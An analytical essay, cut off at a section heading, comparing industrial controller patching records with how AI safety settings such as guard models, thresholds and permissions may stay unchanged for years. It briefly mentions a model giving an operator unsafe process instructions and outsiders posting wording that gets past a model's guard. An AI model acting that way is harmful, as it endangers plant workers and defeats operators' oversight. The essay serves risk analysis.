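# Industrial controller updates as a precedent for AI safety settings that stay in service for years

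## What a safety configuration is, and why industrial controllers are the comparison

A safety configuration is the set of limits on an AI system's behaviour that people can change without retraining the model. It covers the instructions the model receives before every conversation, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the thresholds at which those filters act, the permissions that decide which tools it can use, and the rules for shutting it down. Before a system goes into service, someone usually tests it with these settings and approves the result. After that, a chatbot in its developer's own data centre may get new settings every week, whereas a model that a utility installs on its own server may keep its original settings for the life of the server.

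Industry has long experience with computers in the utility's position. Industrial controllers run factories, power stations and water plants for decades. Their owners seldom update them, and their security settings often stay as they were on the day of installation. This raises the question of whether AI safety settings will also go unchanged for years, but hardly any published argument explicitly uses industrial controllers to answer it. Writers on connected devices, computer security and factory management each make part of the argument, mostly using other precedents.

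### What an industrial controller does

Operational technology (OT) consists of computers and networks that monitor or control physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) used in offices. Its main device is the programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer connected to sensors and to machinery such as pumps, valves or motors. *SoK* (López-Morales, Planta and colleagues, 2024), a survey of PLC security, describes the cycle a PLC repeats while it is switched on: it reads the sensors, runs its program on the readings, and updates the signals to the machinery. Each cycle takes milliseconds and should always take the same time. If a cycle runs too long, a watchdog timer puts the controller into a fault mode.

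The first programmable logic controller (PLC), the Modicon 084, appeared in 1968. Until then, plants had controlled their machinery with panels of electrical relays. Engineers could reprogram the PLC without physically altering the control system, which was its advantage over relays. The PLC, too, was introduced as something easy to change, which is relevant to the argument that AI settings will stay current because anyone can edit them.

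Updating a PLC can mean changing its firmware, its control program or its security settings. A plant can rewrite the control program every year without changing the firmware or the passwords. The firmware is the manufacturer's built-in software, and patches for known flaws often arrive as new versions of it. The plant's engineers write the control program on a separate workstation, and it holds instructions such as "start the pump when the tank falls below two metres". Security settings control who can change the firmware or the control program. They include passwords, open or closed network ports and, on some controllers, a physical key. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, advises plants to leave that key in the "Run" position unless someone is programming the controller.

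NIST puts the service life of OT components at 10 to 15 years and sometimes longer, compared with 3 to 5 years for office equipment. *Catch Me If You Can* (Thomas, Gardiner and colleagues, 2020), a study of flaws in Siemens industrial devices, states that OT systems typically remain unchanged for decades after deployment. That is a different claim from long service life, since a controller could serve for 15 years and receive every patch.

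Plants often don't install updates right away, for practical reasons. Both the vendor and the plant have to test an update thoroughly, and the plant may have to validate the whole system again. Many processes run continuously, so the update has to wait for a planned outage, which the owner schedules days or weeks ahead. In the meantime, the plant can leave the flaw in place and protect the device with a compensating control, such as a firewall.

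### The layers of an AI system

Suppose a waterworks has a PLC from 2008 that doses chlorine, and this year it installed a language model on a server in the control room. Operators type in questions, and the model answers them using the manuals and live sensor readings. It cannot operate any equipment. Plants are already doing something close to this. *We've Seen This Movie* (Brockway, 2026), an essay by a security consultant, describes a maintenance team that loads the manuals and fault history of an unreliable stamping press into a small language model on a device next to the PLC.

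The adviser looks like one product, but it has at least six layers, and they differ in what it takes to change them.

| Layer | Its part at the waterworks | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers the model learned in training, which produce every answer, including any trained-in refusals | Further training, or a new model |
| Standing instructions | Text such as "never suggest a dose above the licensed limit" | Editing a text file |
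| Guard model | A separate model or filter that blocks, say, questions about silencing alarms | Replacing or retraining the guard only |
| Thresholds | The score at which the guard blocks an answer | Changing a number |
| Tool permissions | Access to sensor history, and no access to the PLC | Changing an access list |
| Shutdown rules | Who switches the adviser off, when, and what the operators use instead | Editing a procedure or script |

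The weights are the only part of a safety configuration that can't be changed without training the main model, and they don't change by themselves. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes the usual sequence, in which the developer trains the model, freezes it, evaluates it and deploys it, and the model learns nothing from its users until the next release. A chatbot that recalls a user's name looks it up in stored text. According to the same post, someone can delete a harmful document that a model retrieves, but nobody yet has a reliable way to remove a harmful pattern from the weights.

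It is not always obvious which kind of repair a flaw needs. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) observes that people often take "patching" an AI model to mean retraining it in some way that removes the flaw, but that in a system with several components, more familiar measures such as filtering inputs may be enough. A filter in front of the waterworks' adviser stops a known bad question from reaching the model, but the flaw stays in the model, which would still answer the question badly if it got through.

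Who has access to the layers also matters. The waterworks may well have chosen an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. The developer then cannot reach the copy in the control room, and changing any layer is up to the waterworks or its contractor. If the model runs in the developer's data centre instead, the developer can alter every layer overnight, and the customer may never hear of it.

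A language model's weights roughly resemble a PLC's firmware, because the maker supplies them and the owner can do little with them. Its standing instructions resemble the control program. But a PLC executes its program exactly, so someone who edits a line can say what the machine will now do. Because a language model only tends to follow its instructions, someone who edits a line of them has to test the model to learn the effect.

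### "Not retrained" does not mean "not updated"

An AI system can receive a safety update while its main model stays unchanged. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) demonstrates this with a learned controller that had to avoid collisions. A separate check, called a "shield", intervened when an action would be unsafe given the braking distance. When the experimenters varied the mass and braking force but left the shield's assumptions unchanged, collisions occurred, mostly where the mass was high and the brakes were weak. Correcting the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions across the whole range tested, without retraining the controller. However, the corrected shield intervened more often when the brakes were weak. Retraining the controller as well improved its performance in some configurations and made little difference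 in others.

This kind of shield uses a formula for braking distance, so its maintainers know which number is out of date. The guard on a language model has no such formula, so repairing it may not be as simple. Still, the experiment shows that the phrase "not retrained" does not distinguish a safe system from an unsafe one, since it describes the controller both in the runs that crashed and in the runs that the new shield parameters made safe.

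A model can also keep its weights while the system around it changes into something nobody evaluated. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next release. That is reasonable for the model, but the evaluation may stop applying to the system sooner. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with robots and other AI in physical machines, warns that a safety claim "can lapse without an obvious failure". The causes it lists include fine-tuning and replacing the model, but also firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new tools, network changes, new users and new policies on what the system has authority to do.

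Whether either machine at the waterworks is "unchanged since evaluation" depends on which layer is meant. The PLC passed its acceptance test in 2008. Engineers have since edited its control program each time they replaced a pump, but they have never changed the firmware or the password, which protect it from intruders. The adviser still has the weights the evaluators tested. If a contractor has tightened its instructions twice since then, it has been updated without being retrained. If a manager has allowed it to send new dosing targets straight to the PLC, the weights are still the same, but the evaluation is worth very little because it tested the model only as an adviser, not as an operator. If nobody has touched the adviser but the works has switched to a different chlorine compound, its advice is wrong even though every layer is unchanged. This last problem is called drift, a growing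 mismatch between the conditions a model was trained or tested for and the ones it meets.

### Three meanings of "safe"

Engineers, security specialists and AI researchers use some of the same words for different things, and the comparison with PLCs makes these meanings easy to confuse. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), issued by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies abroad, distinguishes safety from security. In that guidance, "safety" always means functional safety, which requires that the plant not physically harm people or property. "Security" means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, which in practice means resisting attackers. AI researchers also use "safety" to describe a model's behaviour, meaning roughly that the model refuses dangerous requests, follows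 its instructions and doesn't mislead the people who rely on it.

A system can do well on one of these and badly on another. The PLC from 2008 may have a perfect functional safety record and no defence against someone who gets onto its network. Many plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and valves, which brings the process to a safe state when a reading crosses a fixed limit. NIST notes that such systems are often independent of the controls, so that a failure in the controls does not disable them. An independent cut-off for high chlorine could protect a waterworks even if its PLC were hacked or its adviser gave bad advice.

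Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, describe a case where a system fails in one of these senses but not in another. Both work for ABB, which makes automation equipment. They imagine an operator in a process plant who asks an AI support system how to bring the process into a condition that is unsafe but looks more profitable. The standard procedures contain no such instructions, but the model may supply them using information it has about similar processes. If it does, the model's behaviour has failed, although security in the usual sense has not, because there is no intruder. Functional safety may also fail if the operator follows the advice.

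The precedent is limited because nearly all the evidence about neglected PLC settings concerns security, while the worry about AI settings is largely about behaviour. A count of unpatched controllers can be evidence of how organisations treat the settings of equipment that seems to be working, and the comparison has to rest on that. The count is not direct evidence of how a language model will behave in its eighth year.

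### Four claims inside the comparison

The comparison combines four claims, any of which could be true without the others: the systems stay in service for a long time, changing them is costly, their owners leave the settings alone, and risk grows in the meantime.

There is solid evidence that industrial controllers stay in service for many years, but that AI will do the same is still mostly an expectation. Morabito and Tatipamula (2026), in *The Internet of Physical AI Agents*, come closest to drawing the whole comparison. They point out that models, prompts and tool interfaces change within days or weeks, while the robots, medical devices and industrial systems that contain them may stay in service for years or decades. They fear that safety mechanisms, among other things, will become fixed before anyone understands the long-term consequences. Their precedent is the internet of things, where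 makers shipped cameras and sensors with unpatchable firmware and later abandoned them. Tan and Hoffmann add that industrial buyers are used to hardware and software that runs predictably for five to ten years or more, whereas AI brings "uncertain life-time behavior". No on-site language model has yet served that long, and Brockway cites a survey in which about 87 percent of US manufacturing facilities had not meaningfully adopted AI. The waterworks might also buy a new adviser in three years, since replacing a server in the control room is much less trouble than replacing the controller that doses the chlorine.

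Updating the adviser disrupts the waterworks less than updating the PLC. To patch the PLC, the waterworks has to stop dosing or switch to a backup. To change the adviser's instructions, someone edits a file, and if the adviser is offline for an afternoon, the operators work as they did last year. The adviser still needs re-approval, which is the testing, certification or sign-off a changed system goes through before it returns to service. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* proposes a sliding scale, with targeted retests for minor changes and a renewed evaluation of the system when its physical authority or core behaviour changes. If a waterworks has to pay for the full evaluation every time it alters a sentence, being able to edit the file easily won't help much.

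One has to count cases to learn whether owners leave settings alone, because it can't be inferred from how expensive or difficult the settings are to change. Turning a PLC's key back to "Run" takes almost no effort, and NIST still has to remind plants to do it. Neglect can also come from unclear ownership. In Brockway's story of the stamping press, nobody in the company's security department knows that the model exists. Brockway's subject is the split between factory engineers and IT departments, not update rates, but a model that the security department doesn't know about is unlikely to get security updates.

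The growth of risk is the least intuitive of the four, because the machine itself stays the same. Thomas and colleagues examined 207 published flaws in Siemens industrial products and found that the flaws had existed for an average of 5.3 years before they were discovered and disclosed. Disclosure did not make the devices more defective, but more people then knew about the flaws. Automation World's *New Software. Old Hardware. Emerging Problems*, a trade-press interview, says that years of reliable operation can hide a growing security problem. For AI, *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that many of the best-known vulnerabilities have no known fix, and likens them to Spectre, a class of flaws in modern processors that is generally considered unpatchable. At the waterworks, a researcher might publish a way into the 2008 PLC, or a stranger might post wording that gets past the adviser's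 guard. Drift adds risk even without an adversary. Risk does not always grow, however, and a flaw in a controller that no attacker can reach may stay harmless for the controller's whole life.

People draw different conclusions from the precedent depending on which of these claims they accept. Some expect organisations to leave AI safety settings alone for the same reasons they leave controllers alone: the equipment works, changes need approval, and nobody in particular is responsible for making them. Others think the comparison is misleading because most AI safety settings can change without retraining and AI systems keep evolving in service, whereas *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) notes that aircraft software stays frozen after certification. A third group assumes the system will be outdated and thinks the main lesson from factories is to limit what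 it can reach. *SoK* (2026), a survey of frontier AI in critical infrastructure, centres on the closely related question of whether the surrounding system stays safe and recoverable when the AI inside it is wrong, compromised or stale.

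## How often industrial controllers are really updated

The comparison only works if plants really don't update their controllers. Most controllers can be patched, since manufacturers publish new firmware and some owners install it. Many people who work with these machines nevertheless say they cannot be patched at all. *I Can't Patch My OT Systems!* (2025) takes its title from that complaint and looks at workarounds and mitigations for plants that can't patch. Researchers can estimate how many owners install updates, because tens of thousands of industrial devices are reachable from the public internet, and many of them send their firmware version in reply to a simple query.

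### From a published flaw to a patched controller

Suppose someone publishes a flaw in the firmware of the waterworks' 2008 PLC. To remove it, the waterworks needs a fix from the manufacturer, hardware that can run the fix, agreement from whoever maintains the system, a test, and a period when the PLC can stop dosing chlorine. Any of these can delay the update.

A controller's known flaws may have no fix to install. According to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, old controllers often stay in service after the vendor's support ends, and nobody ever repairs their known flaws. A PLC from 2008 could easily be one of them. Newer equipment can have the same problem. *Release the Hounds!* (Pickren, Chhotaray and colleagues, 2024) examined PLCs made by WAGO and found three published flaws still present in the latest firmware, one of them rated 9.8 out of 10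 for severity, so even an owner who had installed every update would have had all three.

In other cases the fix exists but is incompatible with the hardware. In 2014 Siemens added encryption and authentication to the protocol its engineering software uses to communicate with PLCs. Newer models received the change through a firmware update, but the older S7-300 could not. Rodda and Mavroudis (2025) point out in *Analysis of Publicly Accessible Operational Technology and Associated Risks* that an attacker on the network can still read an S7-300's traffic and inject commands. The S7-300 was also one of the two most common Siemens models they found on the internet. It cannot be patched to add these protections, so an owner who wants them has to buy another controller.

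Even if there is a fix and the hardware can run it, the waterworks may not be the one to install it. Plants often buy a control system from a firm that assembles parts from several makers, and that firm or a maintenance contractor looks after it. The contractor will want to know that the new firmware works with everything else it has installed. Occasionally an outside body must approve the update too. In *The complexity of security patching processes within the OT landscape* (Schraven, 2024), a supplier of tank gauges says that the Dutch measurement institute NMi must approve new software for the supplier's calibrated instruments before anyone installs it.

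The next step is testing, mainly for regressions, where something that worked before the change stops working after it. The waterworks' engineers wrote the dosing program against the old firmware, and if the new version handles network traffic differently, a cycle could overrun and put the controller into its fault mode. They could check for this by trying the update on a second PLC of the same model, but *Security Issues on the OpenPLC project and corresponding solutions* (2025) notes that PLCs are expensive, which makes careful testing hard for anyone who can't interrupt the one already in use. A bench test on a spare PLC would also lack the real pump and pipework.

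Finally, the plant has to find a time to interrupt whatever the PLC controls. *IFFSET* (2020) notes that taking an always-on system out of service just to assess its security can be prohibitively expensive for the owner, and so presents a way to test controller software on an emulated copy. Owners therefore usually put off patching until a scheduled production outage, as Wang, Li and colleagues (2017) observe in *Characterizing and Modeling Patching Practices of Industrial Control Systems*.

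If a plant installs patches only during a yearly outage and the contractor finishes testing three weeks late, the patch can miss the outage and wait another year. A patch released just after an outage will wait almost as long, even if everyone does their part promptly.

NIST's guide to OT security accepts this delay and relies on a compensating control to protect the device until it is updated. That is sensible advice for a delay of weeks or months, or perhaps a year. But the scans found many controllers that had gone seven years, through several outages, without a published fix that their hardware could run, and the guide's advice doesn't explain why.

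### Counting updates from the outside

Services such as Shodan and Censys continually probe public internet addresses and store the replies. With some industrial protocols, the reply includes the device's maker, model and firmware version, so a researcher can check the version against lists of known flaws without accessing the device.

Wang and colleagues used three years of this scan data to study how quickly exposed industrial devices were patched after a flaw was disclosed. In the short conference version of their paper, fewer than 30 percent of devices moved to a patched version within 60 days of disclosure, while in the journal version, from the same year, the figure is about 50 percent. Both abstracts describe more than 100,000 devices and a 60-day window, and neither explains the change, so it is probably safest to treat the two figures as a range. If the lower figure is close to 30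 percent, even that is hard to reconcile with the idea that nobody can patch these devices. Sixty days is also short for a plant that stops only once a year, so many of the devices that upgraded probably did not have to wait for an annual outage.

Dodson, Beresford and Thomas (2020) followed more than 10,000 individual devices over four years and found that fewer than 25 percent ever received a software update. More than 60 percent stayed connected at the same internet address for years. Their paper, *When will my PLC support Mirai?*, refers to malware that took over hundreds of thousands of webcams and routers.

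Dodson and colleagues needed a way to recognise individual devices across scans. If scans from 2016 and 2019 both show an Allen-Bradley PLC at the same address, it may be the same machine or a replacement. Allen-Bradley and Siemens PLCs can report a serial number, which shows whether the device is the same. Tridium building controllers, which run things like heating and ventilation, don't report one, so the researchers used the "object name", a label that the user normally types in. It was unique for about 90 percent of the devices. The researchers used these identifiers to search scan records from December 2015 to March 2020 and check whether each device's firmware version had changed between sightings.

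The results differ enormously by type of device. These are the shares of fingerprinted devices, among those that appeared more than once in the Shodan data:

| Device | Firmware update seen | Replaced by another device | Same address throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens PLCs | 0.5% | 1.3% | 73.0% |
| Allen-Bradley PLCs | 1.8% | 5.0% | 85.1% |
| Tridium building controllers | 22.3% | 5.7% | 82.7% |

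Censys data gave a somewhat higher update rate for the Tridium controllers, 29.6 percent. The headline figure of "fewer than 25 percent" greatly overstates how often PLCs are updated, because nearly all the updates happened on building controllers. Dodson and colleagues saw fewer than one in fifty PLCs get new firmware, and replacement of old devices didn't make up for the missing updates. Even among the building controllers on Shodan, more than 70 percent reported a version with at least one known critical flaw that could give an attacker full administrative control.

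The method may undercount the devices that were ever updated, because it detects an update only if it happens between two sightings. A device that was online for a few months had little chance to register one. Short observation periods can't explain the Allen-Bradley figure, though, because 63 percent of those PLCs were present for more than a year. The Siemens figure is less certain, because only about 30 percent of the Siemens devices reported a serial number, and Dodson and colleagues had to assume that the rest behaved similarly.

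Both studies can be right only if they describe different sets of devices, because within one set the share ever updated must be at least as large as the share updated within 60 days. Wang and colleagues examined roughly ten times as many devices as Dodson and colleagues, who followed products from three makers. The table shows how much the choice of product matters, so a different mix of devices could explain the whole gap. Wang and colleagues also began counting when a flaw became public, which is when an owner has the most reason to act, whereas Dodson and colleagues included devices whose makers may have released nothing urgent during the study.

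Replacements might also explain part of the difference. If an owner replaces an old controller with a new one, the address shows newer firmware, and a study that doesn't track serial numbers may count this as an upgrade. Most of the replacements Dodson and colleagues identified showed newer firmware.

More recent evidence doesn't suggest that the problem has gone away. In 2025 Rodda and Mavroudis used Shodan to find 68,243 exposed devices across 15 industrial protocols. About 1,200 were Allen-Bradley MicroLogix 1400 controllers still open to a flaw, disclosed in January 2018, that lets an attacker run code on the controller remotely. Almost 200 controllers had not received a July 2021 patch for a different flaw. Their owners had some excuse, because the manufacturer, Rockwell Automation, still offered the flawed version for download and did not appear to have issued a warning about it.

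Rodda and Mavroudis found about half of the exposed Siemens devices unpatched, and concluded that owners tend to update Siemens equipment more regularly than other controllers. In the earlier tracking study, however, Siemens had the lowest update rate of all. A single scan shows only which version a device is running now, so it can't distinguish a controller that left the factory in 2022 with good firmware from one made in 2015 whose owner has kept it up to date. Dodson and colleagues saw many new Tridium controllers go online with the newest firmware, while few existing ones changed version. So half the Siemens devices could be current even if hardly anyone updates a Siemens PLC after installing it. The tracking study is therefore more useful for a comparison with AI systems that stay in service for years, despite its age.

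### Why neglect had cost so little

Dodson and colleagues found very few attackers targeting exposed controllers, even though those with old firmware seem easy to attack and researchers had been predicting such attacks for nearly a decade.

Researchers obtained a year of records from 120 decoy devices in 22 countries, which a security company had set up to look like industrial equipment. Of about 80,000 interactions, around 1,000 were attempts to change how the equipment behaved. All but nine of those were attempts by variants of the Mirai malware to log in to a decoy router. The researchers also searched more than 70 million posts on cybercrime forums and found fewer than 30 relevant threads. Finally, they checked the roughly 150,000 addresses a day that showed signs of Mirai infection. Fewer than 1 percent also hosted an industrial device, and in those cases the infected machine was probably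 a router that shared the address.

Their explanation is economic. The number of exposed devices was approaching 100,000, but they came from dozens of manufacturers, each with its own hardware and software, so an attack on one product family might reach a few thousand devices at most. A criminal would have to buy expensive controllers to develop the attack. Most PLCs have little spare computing power to steal and no customer records to hold for ransom, and the physical effects of interfering with a controller are hard to predict. The same criminal could attack hundreds of thousands of ordinary computers with existing tools.

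Update rates were also low partly because a small plant that skipped a patch saved the cost of testing and downtime, and usually nothing bad followed. Dodson and colleagues think owners who declined to spend more on security may have been acting rationally. A patch would also have protected some devices less than it seems. Modbus, the most common industrial protocol in the 2025 scan, has no authentication, so a fully updated device that is reachable over Modbus may still accept commands from a stranger. In 2024, malware called FrostyGoop used Modbus commands to shut off the heating in Ukrainian apartment buildings.

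FrostyGoop was not the kind of indiscriminate mass attack that Dodson and colleagues had been looking for. They did expect criminals to take more interest in controllers in future, partly because manufacturers were moving to shared software. A flaw in shared software gives an attacker many more targets, and at least 360 types of device already supported CODESYS, a common system for running control programs. Obscurity had protected neglected controllers, but their owners had not created it and could not preserve it.

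### How one company decides

Scans can reveal old firmware on a device, but not who decided to leave it there. Schraven's master's thesis studies patching from inside a logistics company that stores and handles bulk liquids at several sites in the Netherlands. Schraven observed a security audit and three rounds of patching, read four internal documents, and interviewed three of the company's experts and twelve of its suppliers, whose products range from PLCs to weighbridges and fire alarm panels. Because the thesis covers only one company, it can't establish how common its findings are, but it can show where in the process patches stall.

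The company does not patch its control systems itself. It buys a system, signs a service agreement and assumes that the supplier will handle cybersecurity. One of the experts said, "we want to be unburdened by the OT suppliers". But six of the twelve suppliers pass the patching on to suppliers of their own. The site may therefore email a problem to its supplier, which then sends a support ticket to a software firm that has no contract with the site. One such firm offers free support during office hours and paid support that starts on urgent problems within thirty minutes. Most customers choose the free support. One of those customers told Schraven that quick fixes arrive in a couple of days, while harder ones can take weeks, months or years.

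Schraven also asked who checks the public database of newly disclosed flaws. The first expert said the company doesn't check it. The second thought the global IT/OT team should be checking it, and the third said it was the suppliers' job under their service agreements. Seven of the twelve suppliers weren't checking it either. A flaw could be public for a long time, with a patch available, before anyone responsible for the affected system heard about it.

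Once a patch is ready, the supplier has to arrange a visit, and the site's operations department has to approve the time slot. Scheduling is harder at sites that load and unload continuously than at those that mainly store goods. The visiting engineer needs a work permit with a risk analysis, which someone reads aloud before work begins. Staff scan the USB stick carrying the new software, a precaution they didn't take a few years ago. The engineer then installs the patch and waits for each machine to restart. Handling more than two virtual machines at once seemed too error-prone, so a short outage may not be long enough for all the planned work. Not every engineer knows how to do the work, and some have trouble getting a visa.

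An addendum to the company's service agreements requires suppliers to keep operating systems within 12 months of the latest available security patch. That is much longer than the 60-day window in Wang and colleagues' study, and the company has no performance measures for checking whether suppliers comply. It also can't look up which updates each system has, because its asset register depends on staff entering them by hand. The expert in charge of security policy described the addendum as a template, although it was in force at the Dutch sites.

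One of the most important suppliers, however, studies newly published flaws in detail and installs the latest versions as a preventive measure. It also makes its updates cumulative, so a system that missed the last one catches up with the next. Its equipment sits at the same sites as that of suppliers who don't check for flaws at all, so the difference can't be due to production schedules. Schraven found some resistance to patching at eleven of the twelve suppliers, and the twelfth had outsourced its patching.

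### What scans cannot show

Most of the logistics company's control systems would not have appeared in any scan, because they have no internet connection. *The Global State of Security in Industrial Control Systems* (2021), another scanning study, says that connecting PLCs to the internet is not recommended and that a significant number of industrial devices are probably not connected. All the percentages above come from owners who, deliberately or by accident, connected their controllers to the internet against security guidance.

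This could skew the results in either direction. Owners who put a PLC on the open internet may also be careless about updates, in which case devices behind firewalls are more up to date. But owners with good firewalls may feel safe enough to skip patches. Dodson and colleagues suspect that their findings broadly hold for unconnected devices, because updates to those devices also have to go through integrators, outside installers and testing. Schraven's company is consistent with this, but it is only one company, and it didn't know its own update rate.

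Scans don't capture all the exposed devices. Pickren and colleagues first ran the usual kind of search, for a model number on a standard industrial port, and found 8 addresses with WAGO controllers. They then wrote a program that uses each set of results to find new search terms, such as the wording of a web page title, and it found 7,042. Many firewalls apparently block the industrial ports but let web traffic through to the same controllers. Several PLCs can also share a single public address. Pickren and colleagues estimate that earlier counts were too low by a factor of up to 37. The drop from nearly 100,000 exposed devices in 2020 to about 68,000 in 2025 doesn't show that owners have been disconnecting them, because the two studies searched in different ways.

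Only about a fifth of the Modbus devices found in the 2025 scan returned useful identifying information, and almost none of those gave a firmware version. The evidence on updates therefore comes from a handful of product families that happen to report their firmware versions.

A firmware version also doesn't show whether anyone has updated the control program or changed the passwords. Ma, Wei and colleagues write in *Towards Comprehensively Understanding the Run-time Security of Programmable Logic Controllers* (2022) that a system typically runs for several years on the control program its engineers loaded and that the program doesn't need frequent updates. Pickren and colleagues have some data on security settings, which are closer to AI safety settings. Among owners of the WAGO controllers who used the built-in web pages, only about 26 percent had chosen the encrypted version, compared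 with 89 percent for remote command access. Pickren and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because, on a plant network, the encrypted web connection brings up a security error that the user has to dismiss, while encrypted command access doesn't. The data can't show when anyone last changed these settings, but they do suggest that a small annoyance is enough to keep a protection switched off, even when turning it on is free and requires no outage.

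### Updates are possible, uneven and often never made

Some of the unevenness probably comes from contracts. Dodson and colleagues suggest that contracts may be why Tridium's building controllers got updates so much more often than PLCs did. A maintenance contract for a building may cover the entire system, so one firm has the right to install an update and the duty to check that everything still works afterwards. A contract for a PLC may cover only that device or process, and then nobody is responsible for testing the rest of the plant. The researchers did not examine the contracts, but their explanation matches what Schraven saw.

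The claim that controllers cannot be patched is therefore true of some old hardware and of flaws that the manufacturer never fixed. Owners could update most other controllers, though not always quickly. Some owners update within two months of a flaw becoming public, and others wait for the next outage. But for the great majority of PLCs that anyone has tracked individually, the tracking never detected an update.

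## The case that AI safety settings will stay unchanged for the same reasons

Few of the reasons those PLCs stayed on old firmware were specific to PLCs. Owners had to wait for a supplier, a test and an outage. The machine seemed to be working, and often nobody was responsible for checking whether a fix existed. On this view, an AI model that a manufacturer builds into similar equipment will face the same obstacles, so its safety configuration will change only as often as the equipment does.

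Suppose the waterworks finally replaces its 2008 PLC with one that contains a small model, which monitors the chlorine readings and raises an alarm when they look abnormal. A single number, the threshold, sets how abnormal they have to look. An engineer could change that number in a minute if the model ran in its developer's data centre. But if the PLC's maker has stored the threshold in the firmware, correcting it requires a firmware release, a compatibility check by the contractor, a test and a gap in dosing, and hardly any of the PLCs that Dodson and colleagues tracked got new firmware.

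The argument depends on where the maker stores the setting. If operators can adjust the safety threshold on a screen, they can change it without new firmware. They may still leave it alone, as most owners of WAGO controllers left encryption off even though turning it on was free.

The argument applies even if the model doesn't last for decades. The settings only have to stay in use after the conditions the evaluators had in mind have changed, which could take a year or two.

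### Where a model can take on a product's update cycle

There are at least five kinds of place where a model's developer may be unable to change its settings overnight.

| Where the model runs | Who could send an update | Whether the owner must install it |
|---|---|---|
| A PLC or similar controller | The controller's maker, usually as new firmware | No, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
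| A server in an offline plant | The supplier or a contractor, who has to bring it to the site | No, the plant decides whether and when |
| A robot | The robot's maker, over a network if the robot has a connection | Depends on the terms of sale and on whether the maker can install updates itself |
| An authorised medical device | The manufacturer, after validation and any review the regulator requires | Authorisation of a new version does not by itself oblige a hospital to install it |
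| A downloaded open-weight model | Nobody can send one to the copy, though the developer can publish a new version | No |

According to CISA and its partner agencies, some modern PLCs already use lightweight, pre-trained models to spot anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state. These are predictive models. The agencies say language models are used mostly in business offices, where they may work on data exported from the plant. The part that would go out of date inside a PLC is therefore usually a detection threshold or weights trained on old sensor readings, not a rule about refusing dangerous questions.

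The same guidance advises owners to update and validate their AI models regularly, but it gives no interval, and following it is voluntary. It also recommends designs that push data out of the control network without giving anyone permanent access from outside, and it advises owners to ask whether a vendor's AI can run on site without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud. Both measures help keep intruders out, but they also make it harder for the vendor to correct a threshold remotely, so someone may have to carry the new version in. For the waterworks' adviser, that would probably be a contractor with a USB stick, as at the logistics company Schraven studied.

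The waterworks also has to find out that a correction exists. CISA suggests that vendors should tell customers when they discover that their AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action, and that contracts should let the operator switch AI features off under agreed conditions. A plant whose contract lacks such terms may not be told about a problem. This can happen to plants with old machinery too, because modern software now runs inside systems deployed 30 years ago, as Automation World reported in July 2026.

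Robots have the same problem, with more models per machine. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on humanoid robots, found that most systems stop learning when they leave the laboratory. Developers typically train the models offline and freeze them. The robot then works for months or years while its surroundings and tasks change, its parts wear and its sensors drift. A single humanoid relies on separate learned models for walking, perception, prediction and planning, and updating them all manually is impractical, according to the survey.

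The survey describes how developers build humanoids and doesn't count robots in service. It aims to promote robots that keep learning. Even if a robot's weights are frozen while it is in use, its maker could still send it new ones every month, and the survey has no figures on how often makers do this.

Freezing also has a safety advantage, because the robot in service is still the one that passed the test. Nguyen and colleagues found that existing methods for self-updating robots don't explicitly prevent an update from erasing a safety-critical ability. They also describe a trend that would make updates easier, in which researchers put changes into small, removable modules and leave the main weights unchanged.

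### Medical devices are locked, but not always unchanged

Medical AI has the best public records of these areas, because US manufacturers need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell it. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 authorisations on the FDA's list up to June 2026. Of these, 399 were for imaging systems, such as ultrasound machines and CT scanners, that contain AI functions. Alshahrani points out that users may notice the AI in these machines less than they would notice separate software. A hospital will presumably keep a scanner, and the AI model in it, for as long as the scanner takes good pictures.

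Regulation is another reason to leave a model unchanged. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) reports that medical AI products on the market are "generally locked after authorization or certification" and that any later modification requires controlled validation and regulatory assessment. A locked algorithm always gives the same result for the same input. According to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, China requires locking and does not allow devices to learn while in use. Manufacturers there can handle minor changes themselves but must return to the regulator for major ones. *A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions.

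*From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, says that "most" devices are locked, but the literature gives no exact share. The closest figure comes from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, which found that 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 percent, had a plan for later changes that the FDA had approved in advance. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes how the maker of Fibresolve, a test for a lung disease, used such a plan to update its locked device without a new submission. The other 140 devices can also change, but their makers may have to apply again.

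Many manufacturers evidently do apply again for new versions. The FDA lists successive versions of a product separately, and when Alshahrani merged entries that appeared to be the same device, the 1,614 authorisations became 1,195 devices. Roughly a quarter of all authorisations therefore went to another version of something already on the list. A "locked" device stays the same between updates but can still be updated. The list doesn't show how many hospitals installed the newer versions, and the PLC precedent suggests that installation is where problems would arise.

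A hospital may also have no obvious reason to ask for an update, because the scanner, like the PLC, appears to be working. Afdideh and colleagues note that the FDA's database of adverse events can't capture a gradual decline in a model's performance, because such a decline is not a reportable event.

### Copies that no developer can recall

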